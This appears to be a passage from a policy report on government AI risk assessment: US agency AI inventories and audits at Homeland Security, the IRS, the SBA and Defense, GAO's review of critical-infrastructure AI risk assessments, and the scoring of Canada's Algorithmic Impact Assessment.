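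The department's updated inventory carries the date June 12, 2026, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported its publication in July. The department had filled in most of the fields on risk practices. It had also changed several entries in ways that are hard to reconcile with each other:

- CBP downgraded an identity tool for travellers from high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not". It gave no reason, and it erased the answers about risk practices that it had already filled in.
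- The department made the same change to a database of visa applicants that uses facial recognition to detect fraud. Here it did give a reason, which was that officers use the system as an advanced search function and its output is not a principal basis for any decision.
- ICE moved a licence plate reader back to the pilot stage, although the department listed the tool as operational from September 2025. It deleted the risk fields, all of which had previously read "in-progress".
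- The Transportation Security Administration upgraded a screening tool called Answer Engine to high-impact and described its risk practices, but it marked an appeal process as not applicable.
- ICE listed a translation tool as deployed since June 2025, a year before the public could read that it was in use.

Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology found the first change the most troubling, because CBP "had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it". He praised the translation entry, which names the vendor, the risks and the mitigations, but objected to the delay. He argued that an error by Answer Engine could stop someone from travelling or lead to their detention, so it was odd that nobody could appeal.

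It is unclear whether the licence plate reader fits OMB's limits on the scale and duration of a pilot. ICE may have cut the programme back far enough to qualify, but it published no justification for the change.

Other entries disappeared. ICE retired a résumé-screening tool and its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated people in immigration proceedings from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. Without explanation, the department deleted the entry for AskTSA, an assistant for staff who answer passengers' questions.

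Homeland Security did not comment before FedScoop published. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings attributed some of the variation to different people filling in the inventory, which is plausible because CBP, ICE and the Transportation Security Administration each report their own uses. The Homeland Security case is better evidence of inconsistent method than any comparison between Veterans Affairs and the National Science Foundation, because two facial recognition tools in one department received the same downgrade in the same update and officials explained only one. With the answers erased, a later assessor would also have nothing to compare against to see what had changed.

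Even when the department gives reasons, they can be debatable. It also classes a system called ELITE as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. Immigration officers use the system, which runs on technology from Palantir, to extract information from records such as ["rap sheets and warrants"], as FedScoop reported in January. The department argues that officers review and validate each address before deciding what to do. Under the test in Kupor's hiring memo, that would be enough if officers check the address against another source. If they only glance at it, an outdated record could send them to the wrong home.

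### The tax inspector general's report on the IRS

Auditors with access to internal files can learn more than readers of an inventory. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, the independent auditor of the IRS, reported on the agency's AI risk management on September 24, 2026, according to Targeted News Service's *Treasury IG for Tax Administration* (2026). The auditors interviewed programme managers and data scientists and compared their answers with the impact assessments for five uses of AI.

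Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, quotes the auditors' main finding that one of five cases had documents setting out the processes and procedures used in testing, while the other four had no testing documents. The finding concerns checks on data quality, and the auditors concluded from their interviews that the IRS had been carrying out those checks, even where it had not documented them. Five cases are too few to estimate how common the problem is across the agency.

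Even so, without that record, an independent reviewer who reads only that the data was a good "fit" cannot tell what anyone tested. For the emergency-call software, it could mean that an analyst compared city and rural calls, or that someone checked the file for blank rows and found none.

The unit responsible was Research, Applied Analytics and Statistics, which also compiles the agency's AI inventory. Its managers agreed that better documentation would probably improve decisions about risk. The auditors explained that managers "did not prioritize" documenting the checks or setting a standard procedure for them. They warned that without written procedures, outputs could be inaccurate or biased, which could cause financial losses and damage the agency's reputation.

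Staffing may partly explain the missing records. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the IRS published in March, reports that the same unit lost 63 employees who had worked full-time or part-time on AI, amid the large staff cuts of 2025. The agency's inventory of AI uses had grown from 10 in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. This does not excuse the missing records, but a smaller team with many more systems would be tempted to do a check without writing it up.

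The inspector general recommended that the IRS adopt a standard process for assessing data quality and document whether the data suits the purpose. The IRS agreed and said it had already done so. The inspector general also recommended that the IRS follow OMB's requirements for high-impact AI. The IRS agreed and promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026.

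That promise is arguably more serious than the finding about test documents, because it implies that the IRS was still using high-impact AI without a finished assessment in September, months after OMB's deadline for stopping such use. Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, likewise reports that the agency had not yet assessed the risks in some cases. It is unclear whether the IRS met the November date.

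An assessment process cannot cover an AI system that is missing from the inventory. GAO found that the IRS had left out several AI tools it had contracted for to help build criminal cases. The IRS listed other systems late, including one that looks for possible insider threats, which it began work on in November 2022 but did not add to the inventory until June 2025. IRS officials said that the rules on what to list had changed and that it took time to tell everyone. More than a quarter of the entries also lacked information on how the AI would benefit the agency. OMB asks for this in the first part of the impact assessment, so many teams would have had to start theirs from scratch.

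### A disputed fraud pilot at the Small Business Administration

Managers at the Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, disagreed with the agency's inspector general about whether an AI system was high-impact. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) describes the inspector general's advisory, made public on September 28, 2026. In January, the SBA had signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic relief loans, but it did not list the pilot in its inventory. The inspector general believed the pilot met OMB's definition of high-impact AI. SBA managers said it did not, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent.

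The managers' best argument is probably that a flag is only a lead. An investigator still has to examine the loan, and a court decides whether anybody committed fraud. The inspector general could answer that being investigated is already serious for a small business. If the software picks which files investigators open, its output is the principal basis for opening an investigation, whatever happens afterwards.

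So the dispute is about whether the decision that counts is the choice to investigate or the eventual finding of fraud, and OMB's definition does not settle this. Under the IRS's broader "informs or influences" wording for tax audits, an SBA official would have had to start from the opposite presumption. Two agencies could therefore both use software to pick out suspicious files, but only one would need an impact assessment.

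The managers could have argued instead that the system was exempt as a pilot. That argument became harder to make in July, when SBA (2026) announced a new phase that "formalizes" the pilot and uses Palantir's software to help identify, investigate and prosecute fraud in two large loan programmes.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) published no AI inventories from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Its first, published in March 2026, listed seven uses. Officials told GAO that the seven uses were in early development and "not close to full implementation". MeriTalk also reported that the SBA had left out an earlier machine-learning tool that ranked pandemic loans for human review.

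SBA managers told the inspector general that they had spent the past year on computer infrastructure, cloud services and network reliability, which would prepare the agency for more advanced tools. The inspector general found that the SBA had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had not convened its AI governance board. The managers had therefore concluded that the pilot was not high-impact without an agreed procedure that an auditor could check. The SBA accepted all six recommendations, including one to develop such a process, and its deputy chief information officer, Douglas Robertson, acknowledged that the agency had not completed every OMB requirement. The SBA could still decide under a new process that the pilot is not high-impact.

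### The Defense Department

The Defense Department does not have to list its individual AI uses, but its officials reported a total of 378 as of February, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, dated October 14, 2026. One is Maven, which detects objects in imagery and video for military commands. Maven is presumably a national security system and so outside OMB's rule.

The department has its own approach, called Responsible AI. It adopted ethical principles in 2020, and in 2022 it listed 64 lines of work to put the approach into practice. A central office under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer provides guidance, and the military services and defence agencies carry it out. Part of the department's argument for the approach is that people will adopt AI faster if they trust it.

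The emphasis on speed has since grown. In a January 2026 strategy, the Secretary of Defense called for an "AI first" fighting force and set new timelines for development. In August 2025, the department had moved the chief AI officer down a level, from reporting to the Deputy Secretary to working under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

GAO found problems with collaboration and staffing. It recommended that the chief AI officer define roles and meeting frequency for the forum where the department's components discuss and resolve Responsible AI issues. It also called for action on the shortage of suitable staff, and suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI. These recommendations concern organisation, so they are little help in judging how well the department assesses any one system. A working forum would still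 help keep assessments consistent. If the Army and the Navy bought the same target recognition software and rated its risks differently, someone would probably notice the difference there.

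## Seventeen US assessments of AI risk in critical infrastructure

The federal government has also assessed AI risks to the country's power stations, water plants and telephone networks, most of which private companies and local authorities operate. In Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, President Biden gave the federal agencies responsible for protecting this infrastructure 90 days to assess how AI might endanger it and told them to repeat the assessments every year. Each assessment covered a whole sector, such as energy or dams, whereas OMB's memos deal with a single use of AI by a single agency.

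Federal policy divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, each with at least one lead agency. Nine lead agencies produced 17 assessments, one for each sector and one for elections, a subsector of government facilities. The agencies submitted them to the Department of Homeland Security by January 2024, as required. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that coordinates this work, supplied a common template and led nine of the assessments.

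GAO reviewed all 17 assessments and published its audit in December 2024 (GAO-25-107435). None of the assessments fully measured how large any risk was. They were first attempts, from January 2024, but the finding is probably the best public evidence of what happens when several agencies fill in the same AI risk template.

### The three categories of risk

CISA sorted the risks into three categories. *Attacks using AI* are physical or cyber attacks that someone plans, improves or scales up with AI. For example, a criminal could clone a water plant manager's voice, call the night operator and ask for the password to the chlorine controls. *Attacks targeting AI systems* are attempts to manipulate AI that supports infrastructure. Someone could feed false meter readings to software that forecasts electricity demand, so that the grid operator runs too few power stations on a freezing evening.

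*Failures in AI design and implementation* occur without an attacker. Software that controls a dam's gates might open them too late in an exceptional storm because its developers trained it on data from twenty years of mild weather. These failures are safety risks, while both kinds of attack are security risks.

The template was for assessing a whole sector, so it could include attacks that use AI, which was a clear advantage over an assessment of a single system. Staff at a water plant with no AI can still be fooled by a cloned voice, and an assessor who started from a list of the plant's AI systems would miss that risk.

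The boundary between attacks and failures is less clear in practice. If the dam's gates open at the wrong moment, engineers might need weeks to work out whether somebody had tampered with a sensor or the model had made a mistake. Companies have a similar problem before anything goes wrong. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a workshop with officials, researchers and representatives of five sectors, found that organisations were often unsure how to use the government's AI risk framework alongside its cybersecurity framework. One participant described AI risk as a "hot potato" that executives pass to each other.

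### GAO's six activities and the scores

GAO took six activities from existing federal guidance, including a 2012 guide to risk assessment from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and checked the list with its own experts and outside ones, such as those at the Department of Homeland Security. GAO rated an activity as "fully" addressed if the assessment contained every element of that activity, and "partially" addressed if it contained at least one but not all.

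| Activity | What GAO looked for | Fully | Partly | Not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document the method | Purpose, scope, sources, analytical approach, and constraints or assumptions | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identify uses | Actual or potential uses of AI in the sector | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Identify risks | Threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and level of impact | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Evaluate the level of risk | A measure that reflects both likelihood and impact | 0 | 0 | 17 |
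| Identify mitigations | Strategies for reducing the risks | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Map mitigations to risks | The risks that each strategy should help address | 0 | 7 | 10 |

Most assessors described threats, vulnerabilities and impact, but only one of the 17 assessments included likelihood. That assessment must have lacked one of the other three elements, because no assessment got a full score for identifying risks.

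The high scores are only partly reassuring, because an agency could score fully on mitigations by documenting some, and GAO did not check whether they worked. One agency listed testing, fail-safe systems and a "kill switch" for AI that an attacker had compromised. Another proposed tracking the data that goes into AI models to detect tampering. Both ideas are sensible, but the score does not depend on whether any power company or hospital has adopted them.

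The perfect score on uses has a similar weakness. Homeland Security counted more than 150 beneficial uses of AI in the assessments and grouped them into ten categories, such as forecasting and event detection. Crichton and colleagues read several agencies' reports on AI in their sectors and often could not tell what type of AI the reports described. The Energy Department's summary report covered AI that helps control energy infrastructure without specifying whether this meant generative AI (the technology behind chatbots) or older predictive models. It was also unclear whether operators were already using AI in some of these ways or had only read about them. Energy's full assessment may have been more specific than its summary. An assessor needs to know which type of AI is in use because a generative model can invent a plausible instruction, a risk that a simple forecasting model doesn't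 pose.

GAO did not name the sectors behind its individual findings, because the details could be sensitive. It did publish how many activities each sector addressed fully, partly or not at all, and some of the individual results can be worked out from those numbers. For example, the government facilities assessment fully addressed two activities and did not address the other four. Given the totals in the table, it must have described its method and the uses of AI but no risks or mitigations.

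The nine assessments that CISA led are more useful for judging consistency. By the same arithmetic, four of them (communications, elections, emergency services and nuclear) partly mapped mitigations to risks, and the other five (chemicals, commercial facilities, critical manufacturing, dams and information technology) did not map them at all. CISA wrote the template itself, so confusion about what it required is unlikely to explain why the assessments differed on such a basic point. Different staff may have written them, or some industries may have contributed more detail.

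### Why the missing likelihood matters

Without a likelihood, an assessor can rank risks only by how bad they would be. Suppose a faulty gate controller could cause a flood costing $50 million, while a faulty pump scheduler could cause a loss of $200,000. The flood ranks first by severity. But if the flood would happen once in a thousand years and the pump failure every month, the flood would cost an average of $50,000 a year and the pump failures $2.4 million. An official might still reasonably deal with the flood first because people could drown, but would want to know whether the chance of a flood in any year is one in a thousand or one in ten.

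Omitting likelihood also hides the benefit of many mitigations. A kill switch limits the damage once something has gone wrong, so an assessor can describe its effect as lower severity. Testing mostly makes a malfunction less likely, which an assessment without likelihood can't show, so a sector that tests its software thoroughly looks the same as one that doesn't. The assessor can't state the residual risk either, so nobody can judge whether the mitigations are enough.

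Agencies need the level of risk to decide which mitigations to pay for, but they could have matched each mitigation to a risk without it. For example, an assessor can write that a backup pump addresses pump failure without knowing how often pumps fail. GAO therefore goes too far in its summary when it also blames the missing level of risk for the poor mapping of mitigations to risks. In the body of the audit, GAO calls the missing level only "a contributing factor", which is more plausible.

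### An entry for AI that configures networks

In one assessment, an agency described the risks of using AI to configure, manage, test, deploy and operate physical and virtual networks. GAO doesn't identify the sector, but it is probably communications. The agency wrote that multiple strategies existed for keeping networks reliable and redundant, but it did not name any. Another agency named its mitigations for attacks using AI, but did not link them to the specific risks.

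A network operator could do little with either record, because neither names a strategy that someone could test, price or install, or that an auditor could check a year later. The following illustrative entry would have covered all six activities. All its facts and figures are invented.

| Activity | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Method | *Purpose and scope:* find out how AI could interrupt telephone service in 40 regional networks over the next year. *Sources:* vendors' test results, past outage reports, interviews with engineers. *Approach:* estimate outages per year, then multiply by the people and hours affected. *Assumption:* operators make as many AI-written changes as last year. |
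| Use | An AI tool writes changes to the settings of routers, the machines that direct network traffic. An engineer approves each change. |
| Risk | *Threat:* the tool writes a faulty change. *Vulnerability:* every router in a region accepts the change at once. *Likelihood:* two regional outages a year across the 40 networks, with a plausible range of one to eight. *Impact:* 500,000 people lose service, including emergency calls, for four hours. |
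| Level of risk | 2 outages × 500,000 people × 4 hours = 4 million person-hours without service a year |
| Mitigations | A: try each change on a simulated copy of the network first. B: restore the previous settings automatically when service drops. |
| Mapping | A makes a faulty change less likely to reach the network, and should cut outages from two a year to one every two years. B reduces the impact, and should cut each outage from four hours to one. |

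With both mitigations in place, the expected loss falls from 4 million person-hours a year to 250,000. GAO's six activities do not include recording this residual risk, evidence that A and B work, or the name of anyone responsible for installing them. An agency could therefore score fully on all six without showing whether anyone had dealt with the risk.

Like the "collapsed" rule for emergency calls, mitigation B could help an attacker. Someone who secretly changed the saved settings and then caused a brief outage would cause the changed settings to be installed across the region. That attack needs its own entry with a different mitigation, such as storing the settings where the AI tool and its users cannot change them.

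### The reasons agencies gave

Agencies told GAO that the 90-day deadline was a significant challenge. MeriTalk reported that Dave Hinchman, a GAO director, agreed it was "not a lot of time for an agency to get something up and running". The agencies had even less time with the template, which CISA provided in December 2023. Many also had to consult industry. Of the 18 industry councils GAO heard from, 17 said an agency had asked for their views on AI risks. *CISA confers with critical infrastructure groups on AI risk assessments* (Mitchell, 2024) reports that, while the work was still under way, CISA thanked its industry partners for their help given the "quick timelines".

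Most agencies also said that they had little information about AI uses or risks in their sectors and that uses were changing quickly. CISA officials said they had therefore concentrated on finding use cases and information about their risks. They expected that historical data might stay scarce.

The third reason was incomplete guidance, and it fits the scores best. CISA's 2023 template had sections for the method, the uses and risks of AI, and the mitigations, but neither the template nor the guidance covered likelihood, the level of risk or the mapping of mitigations to risks. Agencies did well on method, uses and mitigations, but none fully completed any step that CISA had left out. If the only problem had been a shortage of time, the gaps would probably have been more scattered.

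A rushed team might plausibly leave out likelihood because it is hard to estimate. Difficulty is a less convincing reason for leaving out mapping, since a team that has already listed its risks and mitigations needs only another column to connect them. The advice behind GAO's six activities was not new, and Homeland Security accepted GAO's recommendation, which weakens any complaint an agency might make that GAO chose the activities after the assessments were finished.

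### Whether likelihood needs a history

CISA officials were right that no sector had a long record of AI failures. An assessor can often estimate a risk without one by splitting an event into steps and measuring each step. In the illustration, suppose each of the 40 networks makes 5,000 AI-written changes a year, or 200,000 in total. The vendors' tests find a serious fault in one change in 10,000, which gives 20 faulty changes a year. In a trial with planted faults, engineers miss one in ten. The assessor can therefore estimate that two faulty changes a year would reach a network, even though no AI tool has ever caused an outage.

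This estimate is weak because engineers may be better at spotting planted faults than the AI's own mistakes, which can look convincing. The estimate rises to eight outages a year if they miss four in ten of the real mistakes, and falls to one if they miss only one in twenty. Even that wide range distinguishes this risk from one that would occur once a century. Records of outages that engineers caused with faulty settings before they used AI help in estimating the impact. GAO prescribed no scale or level of precision, so a rough range would probably have satisfied it. Formal probabilistic methods could refine the estimate later.

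Attacks are harder to estimate because they depend on attackers' decisions. An attacker who finds one network well defended can move to another, so last year's count is a poor guide to next year's. GAO's definition of likelihood partly avoids this problem because it refers to the probability that "a given threat is capable of exploiting a given vulnerability", which testers can measure without waiting for a real attack. If six of their 50 attempts to manipulate the network tool succeed, the probability is 12%.

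This figure doesn't measure how many people will try. GAO defines the level of risk using the probability that the event occurs, so an assessor would also need to estimate the number of attempts. It would be sensible to record the two numbers separately, so that a reader could reject the estimate of attempts and still use the test result.

GAO's definition of impact has a related limitation. It covers harm from unauthorised disclosure, modification or destruction of information, and from the loss of information or of access to a system. These are the usual concerns of information security, and they fit the theft of a customer database better than the flooding of a town by a dam whose software mishandled accurate, authorised data. An assessor who followed the wording closely could leave out the physical harm that makes infrastructure critical.

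Agencies can no longer treat AI-assisted attacks as hypothetical, because some have occurred since the first assessments. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity*, published on November 20, 2026, describes a February attack in which someone with little skill used several commercial AI services to exploit stolen passwords. In June, investigators found that attackers had built a laboratory where AI agents tested malicious software against security products. These two incidents can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many attempts failed or went unnoticed.

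The same difficulty affects accidents because, according to Crichton and colleagues, nobody knows how many of the thousands of organisations in finance, energy and water use AI, or for what. Ten failures a year would be alarming among 20 users but much less so among 20,000. A simple survey of who uses AI for which task would probably improve the estimates sooner than waiting for enough accidents.

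### What happened to the annual assessments

Homeland Security drew on the first assessments for the safety and security guidelines it published for infrastructure operators in April 2024, which were based partly on CISA's analysis of all the sectors. CISA then consulted the lead agencies and issued a new template in August 2024. The template had room for specific threats, vulnerabilities and consequences, and for percentages or rankings. GAO found that it still did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk.

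The new template also linked mitigations to use cases, which is less precise than linking them to risks. In the network illustration, automatic recovery helps against the AI tool's own mistakes but could make a deliberate attack worse, yet it would appear as a mitigation for the whole use case.

In November 2024, the Department of Homeland Security published a broader framework on responsibilities for AI in infrastructure. CISA officials told GAO that it addressed impact but not likelihood. The department then promised in a letter of December 2 to give the lead agencies further guidance with "consequence and likelihood scoring". The guidance would also help them assess how widely a sector had adopted AI and how much control people kept over the AI. The department estimated it would finish the guidance by March 31, 2025, two months after the second round of assessments was due.

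President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, ending its requirement for annual AI assessments shortly before the second round was due at the end of the month. It is unclear whether any agency submitted a second assessment.

The promised guidance then stalled. On March 18, 2025, thirteen days before the guidance was due, Trump signed Executive Order 14239, which started a review of federal preparedness and infrastructure policy. The review covers National Security Memorandum 22, which set out in 2024 how CISA and the lead agencies work together. Homeland Security told GAO that it had paused work under the memorandum and that nobody could develop sector-specific risk assessments until the review ended.

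GAO still listed its recommendation as open in July 2026, with an estimated completion date of March 31, 2027, two years later than originally promised. The annual assessments had therefore stopped as of July. CISA has said it will return to them "as appropriate" once it receives instructions, which does not commit it to restarting them.

Homeland Security has a reasonable case for waiting, because the review could change the sectors or their lead agencies, and CISA would then have to rewrite its guidance. However, GAO asked for a better template, and CISA could add a likelihood column without knowing which agency will lead the dams sector. The sectors also have not changed so far. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* still described 16 of them, with CISA as national coordinator. A 2021 law also requires the lead agencies to assess risks to their sectors,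 although GAO's account of it mentions no yearly schedule or separate treatment of AI.

Trump addressed the subject again in an executive order of June 2, 2026. One of its three main areas is stronger cybersecurity for federal systems and critical infrastructure, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). A month later, Homeland Security still described the sector assessments as on hold.

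CISA may also struggle to find the staff. In October, DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*, reported that the agency was rebuilding after cuts and planned a year-long review of its services. The previous month, it had ended six free cybersecurity assessments for infrastructure operators because of its workload, according to Geller (2026), in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*. Those assessments covered individual organisations and were separate from the AI assessments, but ending them suggests that CISA has little capacity to spare. The White House has also left CISA out of public discussion of its new AI task force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA.

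CISA still has a reason to want comparable ratings. In a memo of November 2, 2026, its acting director, Nick Andersen, made risky dependencies between different kinds of infrastructure a priority for the coming year, according to Geller (2026), in *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*. A telephone network needs electricity, and a power company needs telephones to coordinate repairs. If the energy assessor calls an AI failure "unlikely" and the communications assessor gives no likelihood, CISA cannot work out how often one failure would cause the other.

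## Canada's scored questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must score the risk of an automated decision system before they use it, which the American assessments from OMB and CISA do not require. The score comes from the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), an online questionnaire that supports Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, launched the directive in 2019, and new systems have had to comply since April 2020. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the committee's administrative arm, maintains the questionnaire and oversees compliance. The government amended both the directive and the questionnaire in June 2025.

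### Who completes it and when

The directive covers systems that fully or partly automate an "administrative decision", according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. An administrative decision is one that an official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to grant a visa. Systems that only assist the official also count, so the test is broader than OMB's "principal basis". In March 2026, for example, the government published an assessment of an assistant that searches pay policies for staff who handle pay cases, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2026). Homeland Security, by contrast, treated a search function as a reason to exempt its visa database.

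The Canadian scope is much narrower in another respect. Software that opens the gates of a dam does not need an AIA, even if many people live downstream, because it makes no legal decision about anyone. The emergency-call software would probably not need one either, since sending an ambulance is hard to describe as an administrative decision. Other government rules on security and privacy still apply to such systems.

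The senior official in charge of the programme, normally an assistant deputy minister, is responsible for the assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 28, 2026, tells departments to complete the questionnaire twice. They complete it first at the start of the design phase, when the result can still influence the design, and again just before the system goes into use, to check that the answers describe what the developers built. The department publishes the second version in English and French on the Open Government Portal, the government's public data site. It must then review the assessment on a schedule it chooses, and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

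Existing systems had extra time to meet the amended rules, until June 24, 2026 according to the Button Newsletter. All systems the directive covers should therefore now comply.

### How answers become a level

The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Some answers carry weights that count toward a raw impact score and a mitigation score, according to the Government of Canada's notes to the tool's open-source code. Each published assessment shows the points beside the answer. For example, Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* for an assistant that would help clear a backlog of pay cases shows zero points for the answer that the project was in its design phase.

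The table shows the six groups of risk questions. The last column contains invented scores for hypothetical software that helps the transport department decide whether pilots are medically fit to keep flying.

| Risk area | Examples of what the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points | Pilot software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automation, disadvantaged clients, risk that someone exploits the system | 10 | 22 | 12 |
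| System | Capabilities, who developed it, who is accountable | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | The type of decision | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | Rights, health, livelihoods, ecosystems, and how long the effects last | 20 | 52 | 29 |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, bias and accuracy | 16 | 55 | 28 |
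| Total | | 65 | 169 | 91 |

The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points. Consultations account for 10 of these, and the other 67 are for measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. The final result, which the Secretariat calls the "current score", follows from a simple rule:

- If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, current score = raw impact score.
- If the mitigation score is 80% or more of its maximum, current score = 0.85 × raw impact score.

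The tool converts the current score to a percentage of 169. A result of up to 25% is level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% is level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is level III (high), and above 75% is level IV (very high).

The pilot software's 91 points are about 54% of the maximum, which puts it at level III. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the score falls to 0.85 × 54% = 45.9%, and the software drops to level II. Since 80% of the 77 mitigation points is 61.6, the department needs at least 62 to get this reduction, and anything less leaves the score unchanged.

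The deduction can lower the level only when the raw score is in the lower part of its band. These scores run from 51% to about 59% for level III and from 76% to about 88% for level IV. A system with the maximum raw score would stay at level IV after the deduction.

Because the data questions are worth more than the impact questions, a system with the worst possible answer to every impact question, and no other points, would score 31% and be placed in level II. Full marks for the type of decision would raise its score only to 36%. Most systems with severe effects would score points on other questions too, for example for using medical records. But a simple, well-understood system that handles little personal data could do great harm and still fall short of level III.

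The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because an unknown safeguard earns no credit, but it can understate risk in the risk questions. A team that never asked how the vendor collected its training data could get a lower risk score than a team that asked and found a problem. The department can fill such gaps in the second assessment, just before launch, but only if someone has looked for the answers by then.

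### What each level requires

The level determines which safeguards the department must put in place. The table follows the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation draft that preceded the 2025 amendments. The government renumbered several clauses before adopting them, so the final wording may differ in places.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
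|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one qualified expert; the department publishes the review or a summary | Same as level II | At least two experts |
| Notice to clients | Plain-language notice in every service channel | Same as level I | The notice also points to the published explanation | Same as level III |
| Human involvement | The system can decide alone; staff check quality and can override it | Same as level I | A person makes the final decision | Same as level III |
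| Explanation | A general account of the system on a public website | Also an individual explanation after a refusal or regulatory action | Same as level II | Same as level II |
| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head, the department's most senior official | Treasury Board |

The entries on final human decisions, and on approval at levels III and IV, match the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Under that version, departments did not have to give notice at level I or get approval for a system at level I or II.

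Some duties apply at every level. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists several, including testing the data and model for accuracy and bias before launch and having controls that keep the data traceable and protected.

The requirements increase most between level II and level III. At level III, a doctor or other official would have to decide whether each pilot may fly, and the deputy head would have to approve the software. At level II, the software could renew certificates by itself once an assistant deputy minister had approved it. The department could therefore stop having a person decide each case by raising its mitigation score from 61 to 62, perhaps by consulting one more group. The expert review would not automatically catch this, because the review requirement is the same at both levels, but a good reviewer might ask about it.

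### Safety and security in the questions

The questionnaire covers physical harm more clearly than OMB's list does. Assessors must consider effects on the health and well-being of individuals and communities, how long those effects last, and whether they are reversible. These are reasonable measures of severity, but the questionnaire includes no estimate of likelihood, such as how many unfit pilots the software would pass in a year.

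Most of the safeguards protect the person who receives the decision. This suits benefits and visas, where the usual worry is an unjust refusal. For the pilot software, the more dangerous error is to approve someone who is likely to black out at the controls. A pilot who loses a certificate gets an explanation and can appeal, but a wrong approval is likely to go unchallenged because the pilot has no reason to complain and the passengers do not know a decision was made. In the 2024 draft, the government proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected impacts and cases where staff override the system. Records of unexpected impacts and overrides could reveal wrong approvals, but only if somebody re-examines pilots whom the software has passed.

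The questionnaire covers security in a few places. The project questions address the risk that someone exploits the system, which could include pilots learning which symptoms to leave off a form. The data questions address security classification, and the privacy measures include building security into the design. The whole project area is worth only 22 points, so the risk of an attack can raise the total score only modestly. As in the United States, most of the security analysis belongs in a separate document. The government's general security policy requires departments to carry out a security risk assessment during development, but the assessment's findings do not count toward the AIA score.

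The 2023 directive also required plans for keeping a service running if a higher-level system became unavailable. The 2024 draft omitted that clause and tied the security assessment to protections for information and technology instead. Departments may have the same duty under other security rules, but someone who reads only the AIA would not learn what happens to pilots' renewals if the software crashes.

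In *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), AIGS Canada, a group that works on AI governance and safety, asked the government to go much further. It recommended continuous monitoring, scenario planning and mandatory *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It compared these safeguards with those in nuclear power and aviation. Such safeguards would be excessive for an assistant that searches pay policies, but they seem proportionate for software at level IV, where the effects may be irreversible. Unlike a points total, a safety case would also require the department to describe a specific failure and the evidence against it.

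### What a single mitigation score hides

The pilot software might have three main risks: passing an unfit pilot, grounding a healthy one, and leaking medical records. Suppose the department encrypts the records, sets up an appeal process, keeps an audit trail and consults widely. With enough such measures, it could reach 62 points, which would reduce the raw score by 15%. Neither encryption nor an appeal process stops an unfit pilot from flying, but the deduction applies to the whole raw score, including the points for danger to passengers.

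A reader would have to go through the published answers and match measures to risks to find out whether any measure dealt with that danger. Most of the US sector assessments omitted this matching step. The answers might still not be enough, because the categories of mitigation have no heading for physical safety. A repeat examination by a second doctor, for example, would fit only awkwardly under data quality or procedural fairness. A department can also miss up to 15 points and still reach the threshold, and those points could be for the measures that matter most for its system.

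The size of the deduction is hard to justify as an estimate of reduced risk. The same safeguards take about 5 points off a raw score of 30 and 25 points off a raw score of 169, although nothing suggests that they work five times as well on the riskier system. Raising the mitigation score from 62 points to 77 does not increase the deduction.

Because the deduction is at most 15%, a department cannot lower a system from level IV to level I by promising mitigation measures. The Secretariat also specifies that carrying out the measures required at a given level does not lower the level. Otherwise a department could introduce human review because a system was at level III, use the review to bring the system down to level II, and then stop reviewing. A mostly unmitigated score is a good way to decide how much scrutiny a system deserves, but it doesn't measure residual risk.

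### What the published assessments contain

The portal has a collection of AIAs from several departments. The Government of Canada lists assessments of the ArriveCAN app's recognition of vaccination certificates, facial recognition for passports, and the border agency's smartphone app for reporting remotely, which also uses facial recognition. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* describes one of the clearest security uses, air cargo targeting, which assesses the risk of shipments before they are loaded onto planes bound for Canada.

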